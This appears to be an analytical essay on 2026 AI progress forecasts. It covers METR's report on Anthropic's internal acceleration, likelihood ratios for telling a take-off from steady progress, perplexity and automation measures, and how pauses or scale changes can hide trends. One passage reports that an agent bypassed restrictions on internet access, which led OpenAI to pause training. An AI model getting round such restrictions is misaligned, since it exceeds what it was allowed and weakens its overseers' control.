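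On 21 November, Naam praised the forecasters' earlier accuracy but argued that they had built their models before data from real work existed. He thought they should now prioritize that data, including the OpenAI and Google records on which he based his own doubts.

Gary Marcus had pointed out in May, after METR measured Mythos, that the popular chart requires only 50 percent success, covers only software tasks and stops at jobs of a day or two, whereas engineers may run projects for months. In the same article, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he attributed much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and checkers. His objection about success rates is weaker against Kokotajlo's forecast, which uses the 80 percent horizon and requires a year of work. The forecast is more vulnerable to his point that the chart covers only software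 tasks, because a superhuman AI researcher must also judge which questions are worth asking.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that the most alarming short-term predictions were still outliers. Even most people who feared an AI takeover thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months away.

### Who underestimated and who overestimated

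Forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores and overestimate how much AI would help with real work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach 24 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

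*AI 2027* made the opposite error about real work. In an early grading, its authors found that progress was running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, but that the uplift from AI was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Second Thoughts objected that the overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One author replied that company revenue, which had been at 80 percent of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

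By August, the AI Futures Project considered its biggest quantitative error to be its prediction that public attention to AI would rise, since the survey it used showed no increase. Its scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened. Its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months. In 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because models usually have undiscovered faults. In August he still thought 2030 was the better date.

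If METR's estimate is right, the help that AI gives researchers has caught up with the scenario very quickly. The estimate may instead be too high, in which case the group's August forecast was better than the group now believes.

### New evidence, or one redacted report?

Forecasters were moving their dates earlier even before METR published anything about Anthropic's pace. The April and August revisions relied on other evidence, and in October Mowshowitz noted in *AI #190* that forecasts for recursive self-improvement were moving into 2027. But Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their November update, and nothing else published in those twelve weeks obviously explains Lifland's jump.

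Outsiders cannot check much of that evidence. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them read the same report and know each other's work. Kokotajlo defers partly to Lifland and Greenblatt. Cotra works at METR, and Mother Jones notes that she and Christiano are married.

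A surprising measurement should also persuade people less than an expected one. Suppose METR's findings would be five times as likely if the true AI-attributable acceleration were at least 1.7 than if it were lower. Someone who had given that level a 4 percent chance should then raise the chance to about 17 percent. To reach 50 percent, they would need findings 24 times as likely. The group could reasonably answer that the 4 percent was too low because it came from a faulty model, but that fault would also be a reason to doubt the dates the model now produces.

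Some of the revision would be justified even without METR's evidence. Staff surveys point to mid-2028 and Anthropic's automation chart to late 2027, both well before Lifland's August date for a lesser milestone. But both come from Anthropic, and staff have proved poor judges of their own productivity. Kinniment and colleagues published evidence on public models on 20 November that is easier to examine, but continued exponential improvement on some tasks fits the older, later dates just as well as the new ones. The case for 2027 in particular still depends mostly on what METR saw inside one company.

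## Which observations would tell a take-off from a fast but steady trend?

For about six months, a take-off would look almost the same on the ECI as fast but steady progress. After a year, the scores in the two cases would usually be far apart, unless companies had paused development or the scale had changed. Evidence from inside the companies could reveal the difference sooner, but outsiders see little of it.

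### Four hypotheses and one index

Suppose an observer notes the best ECI score today and waits. Here are four hypotheses about what happens next:

- **Fading jump.** The gains from reasoning models run out, and progress falls back to 7 points a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's new task set of January 2026, expected a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027.
- **Old trend.** Progress continues at 14 points a year, its pace since September 2024.
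- **Doubled pace.** Progress runs at 28 points a year and stays there.
- **Take-off.** Progress starts at 28 points a year and keeps speeding up, reaching 56 after twelve months.

The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In the take-off, the gain after *t* years is 28(2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2.

| Months | Fading jump | Old trend | Doubled pace | Take-off | Odds for take-off over doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
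| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7 | 7.6 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 16.7 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 21 | 27.5 | 11 to 1 |
| 12 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 40 | 3,000 to 1 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. It assumes that the observed gain equals the take-off prediction and that measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for 3 December 2026, which is about the width this error implies.

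With those assumptions the ratio is e^(d²/2σ²), where *d* is the gap between the two predictions and σ is the error. At six months the gap is 2.7 points, less than one standard deviation. At twelve months it is 12 points, or four standard deviations. Because the ratio grows exponentially with the square of the gap, the evidence is weak for months and then quickly becomes strong.

The ratio multiplies the observer's starting odds. Someone choosing between these two hypotheses who initially gave the take-off a 33 percent chance would raise it to 43 percent after six months and 85 percent after nine. Even if the doubled pace were true, noise would put the six-month reading closer to the take-off's prediction about one time in three.

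A gain of 14 points in six months favours the doubled pace over the old trend by about 15 to 1. An observer would therefore probably know that progress had sped up well before knowing whether it was still speeding up.

The 3,000 to 1 ratio is less reliable than it looks. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the index is faulty, in which case any gain from 0 to 50 points is equally likely. The ratio then falls to about 120 to 1.

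It also depends on knowing that the steady alternative is 28 points a year. A steady 39 points a year would produce gains of 19.5 points after six months and 39 after a year, each within 3 points of the take-off's. Those two readings would favour the take-off over that pace by only about 1.7 to 1. After 18 months the take-off's gain would be 74 points, and no steady pace would come close to all three readings. They would favour the take-off over the best-fitting steady pace, about 46 points a year, by roughly 180 to 1 if the errors were independent.

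### Scores of unreleased models

Four kinds of evidence might help before the public scores do.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | The company and any evaluators it admits | METR's report on Anthropic, and some figures in system cards |
| Progress at fixed compute | The company and any evaluators it admits | Mostly indirect signs, such as how well OpenAI's models predict text |
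| Research done without human help | The company | Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's charts of research tasks |
| Repeated speed-ups | Anyone, for released models | Epoch AI's scores and METR's time horizons |

In METR's graph, Anthropic's internal models were only about three weeks ahead of its public ones, so an insider who saw the internal scores would get the twelve-month reading about three weeks early. Insiders benefit more from getting extra readings, which let them tell a single strong model from a steeper trend.

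That benefit requires continuing access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, which could allow a series of assessments instead of just one. But the company still decides whether to grant such access.

Internal scores can mislead when a company changes the size of its models. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that a developer gets a one-time gain when it adds a larger class of model to its range. Comparing models within a class should remove that gain, and the commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.7 had stayed on the earlier Opus trend. However, Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's output, in which case Opus's steady progress would have depended on Mythos's jump.

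### Progress at fixed compute

Progress at fixed compute is how much better a model gets when a company trains it with newer methods but the same amount of computing. A feedback loop in software should show up here first. Training compute typically grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute grew no faster than that, doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 40-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.4 times the old speed, so the change would be easier to see in progress at fixed compute than in the overall pace.

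A company can measure algorithmic efficiency on small training runs every few weeks, without waiting for its next big model. But a method that works in a small run may add little in a large one, or the reverse. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, but outsiders have little evidence.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published on 22 November 2026, offers a partial substitute. It gives the company's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text kept out of its training, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.8 lowers that number to 2.2.

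These figures don't hold compute fixed, so perplexity can fall because of a bigger training run or a better method. They also leave out everything after pretraining. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models came out almost three years apart. The ECI rose from 126 to 153 between the same two models. A forecaster who relied on perplexity would have missed the 2024 trend break.

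The curve fell steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. If the company's account of its own work is right, a key measure of progress accelerated without AI being the main cause. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but concedes it is possible, because OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

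### Research done without human help

A take-off requires AI to do more and more of the research, so the share it does alone is the most direct evidence about the mechanism. But the share is hard to convert into speed. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research is then 1/(1 − s) times as fast: twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times at 90 and twenty times at 95. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the speed, just as going from 0 to 50 does. The measure is least reliable at high shares, when it matters most. At 95 percent, a rating error of 2 points either way means a speed anywhere from 14 to 33 times the original.

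A low share doesn't rule out a large speed-up either, because AI can help with work that people still lead. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic was already watching for signs of acceleration, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that the company shared some of the results in an unpublished document.

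Even a constant bias in staff surveys can considerably change the measured growth rate. Lifland and colleagues argue that if Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI speeds up their coding, the growth in their answers is still informative unless the exaggeration is growing too. The answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings. But if staff had overstated their speed by 20 percent both times, the true values would be about 1.04 and 3.3, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled nearly six times, which is faster than the reported growth.

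*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures together because no single one is reliable. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how many they employ, what they use their computing for, and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff. The last figure would help economists estimate AI's share of research spending, which largely determines whether the loop can sustain itself. Outsiders can estimate headcount and the use of computing from public sources. The paper suggests that companies report more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals.

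### One speed-up or several

A feedback loop strong enough to run away should produce one speed-up after another, because each better model makes the next one arrive sooner. At the doubled pace, every 14-point gain in ECI takes six months. In the take-off example, successive 14-point gains take 5.2, 4.0, 3.2 and 2.7 months.

Like Cotra, 80,000 Hours treats the persistence of Anthropic's acceleration as evidence that AI caused it. But persistence is a weaker test of a take-off than a further increase in pace. If progress speeds up once and then holds steady, that fits the doubled pace better than the take-off, whatever caused the speed-up.

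Anyone can look for repeated speed-ups in public scores, but noise in the data can easily look like one. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method had a 38 percent false-alarm rate. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when there was one as when there wasn't.

By the end of November 2026, public scores showed a possible first speed-up at a second company, OpenAI. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, which makes it less likely that Fable's high score was a fluke. Astra scores about six points above OpenAI's September model and raises the company's average gain since GPT-5 from 16 points a year to about 18. Neither company's public scores yet show a second speed-up.

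### How a pause hides an acceleration

These comparisons assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, which was not true for parts of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary worldwide slowdown.

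Suppose the take-off in the example is real, but every company stops development for three months of the year. The gain over the remaining nine months is 27.5 points, almost exactly what the doubled pace would produce in a full year. If they stop for six months, the gain is 16.7 points, only slightly more than under the old trend. An observer who counted calendar months, including the pause, would conclude that progress was steady and might be surprised by how fast it was once work resumed.

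A pause can also make a steady trend look like an acceleration. If companies stop releasing models while research continues, the next release includes several months of progress at once. On the old trend, if three months passed without a release and a model released in the fourth caught up, that month would show a gain of 4.7 points, an annual rate of 56 points. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's gain might be this kind of catching up, though no one can tell how much from the public scores. To interpret a trend after a pause, an observer needs to know whether the company stopped releases, large training runs or research, and for how long.

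Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI better. If companies adopted a limit on perplexity alone, the perplexity curve would flatten because of the agreement, but reasoning could still improve. Mint's *Explained* reports that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

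### How a new scale imitates one

METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shows that changing a test can raise the measured rate of progress over the same years. *METR Time Horizons* compares the old growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year with a new one of tenfold. Part of that difference comes from starting the trend later, but the new tasks also raised measured growth for models released since 2023, from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

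Perplexity has a similar weakness, because it depends on how a program divides text into tokens. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.9 per token, the total loss is 900. Dividing the same passage into 900 tokens would raise the average to 1.0, even if the model predicted the passage equally well. Zvi notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later fall look more sudden.

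No model can predict text perfectly, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero, but its value is also unknown. If the minimum is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.80 removes 18 percent of the avoidable loss, and if it is 0.65, the same step removes 42 percent. Loss is therefore another scale without a fixed unit, and its curve could flatten near the minimum even while models improve as fast as before.

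The best way to avoid mistaking a change of scale for a real break is to score models from before and after the apparent break on both the old and new scales. If the break appears only on the new scale, the change of scale may have caused it, or the old tests may have become too easy to register the improvement.
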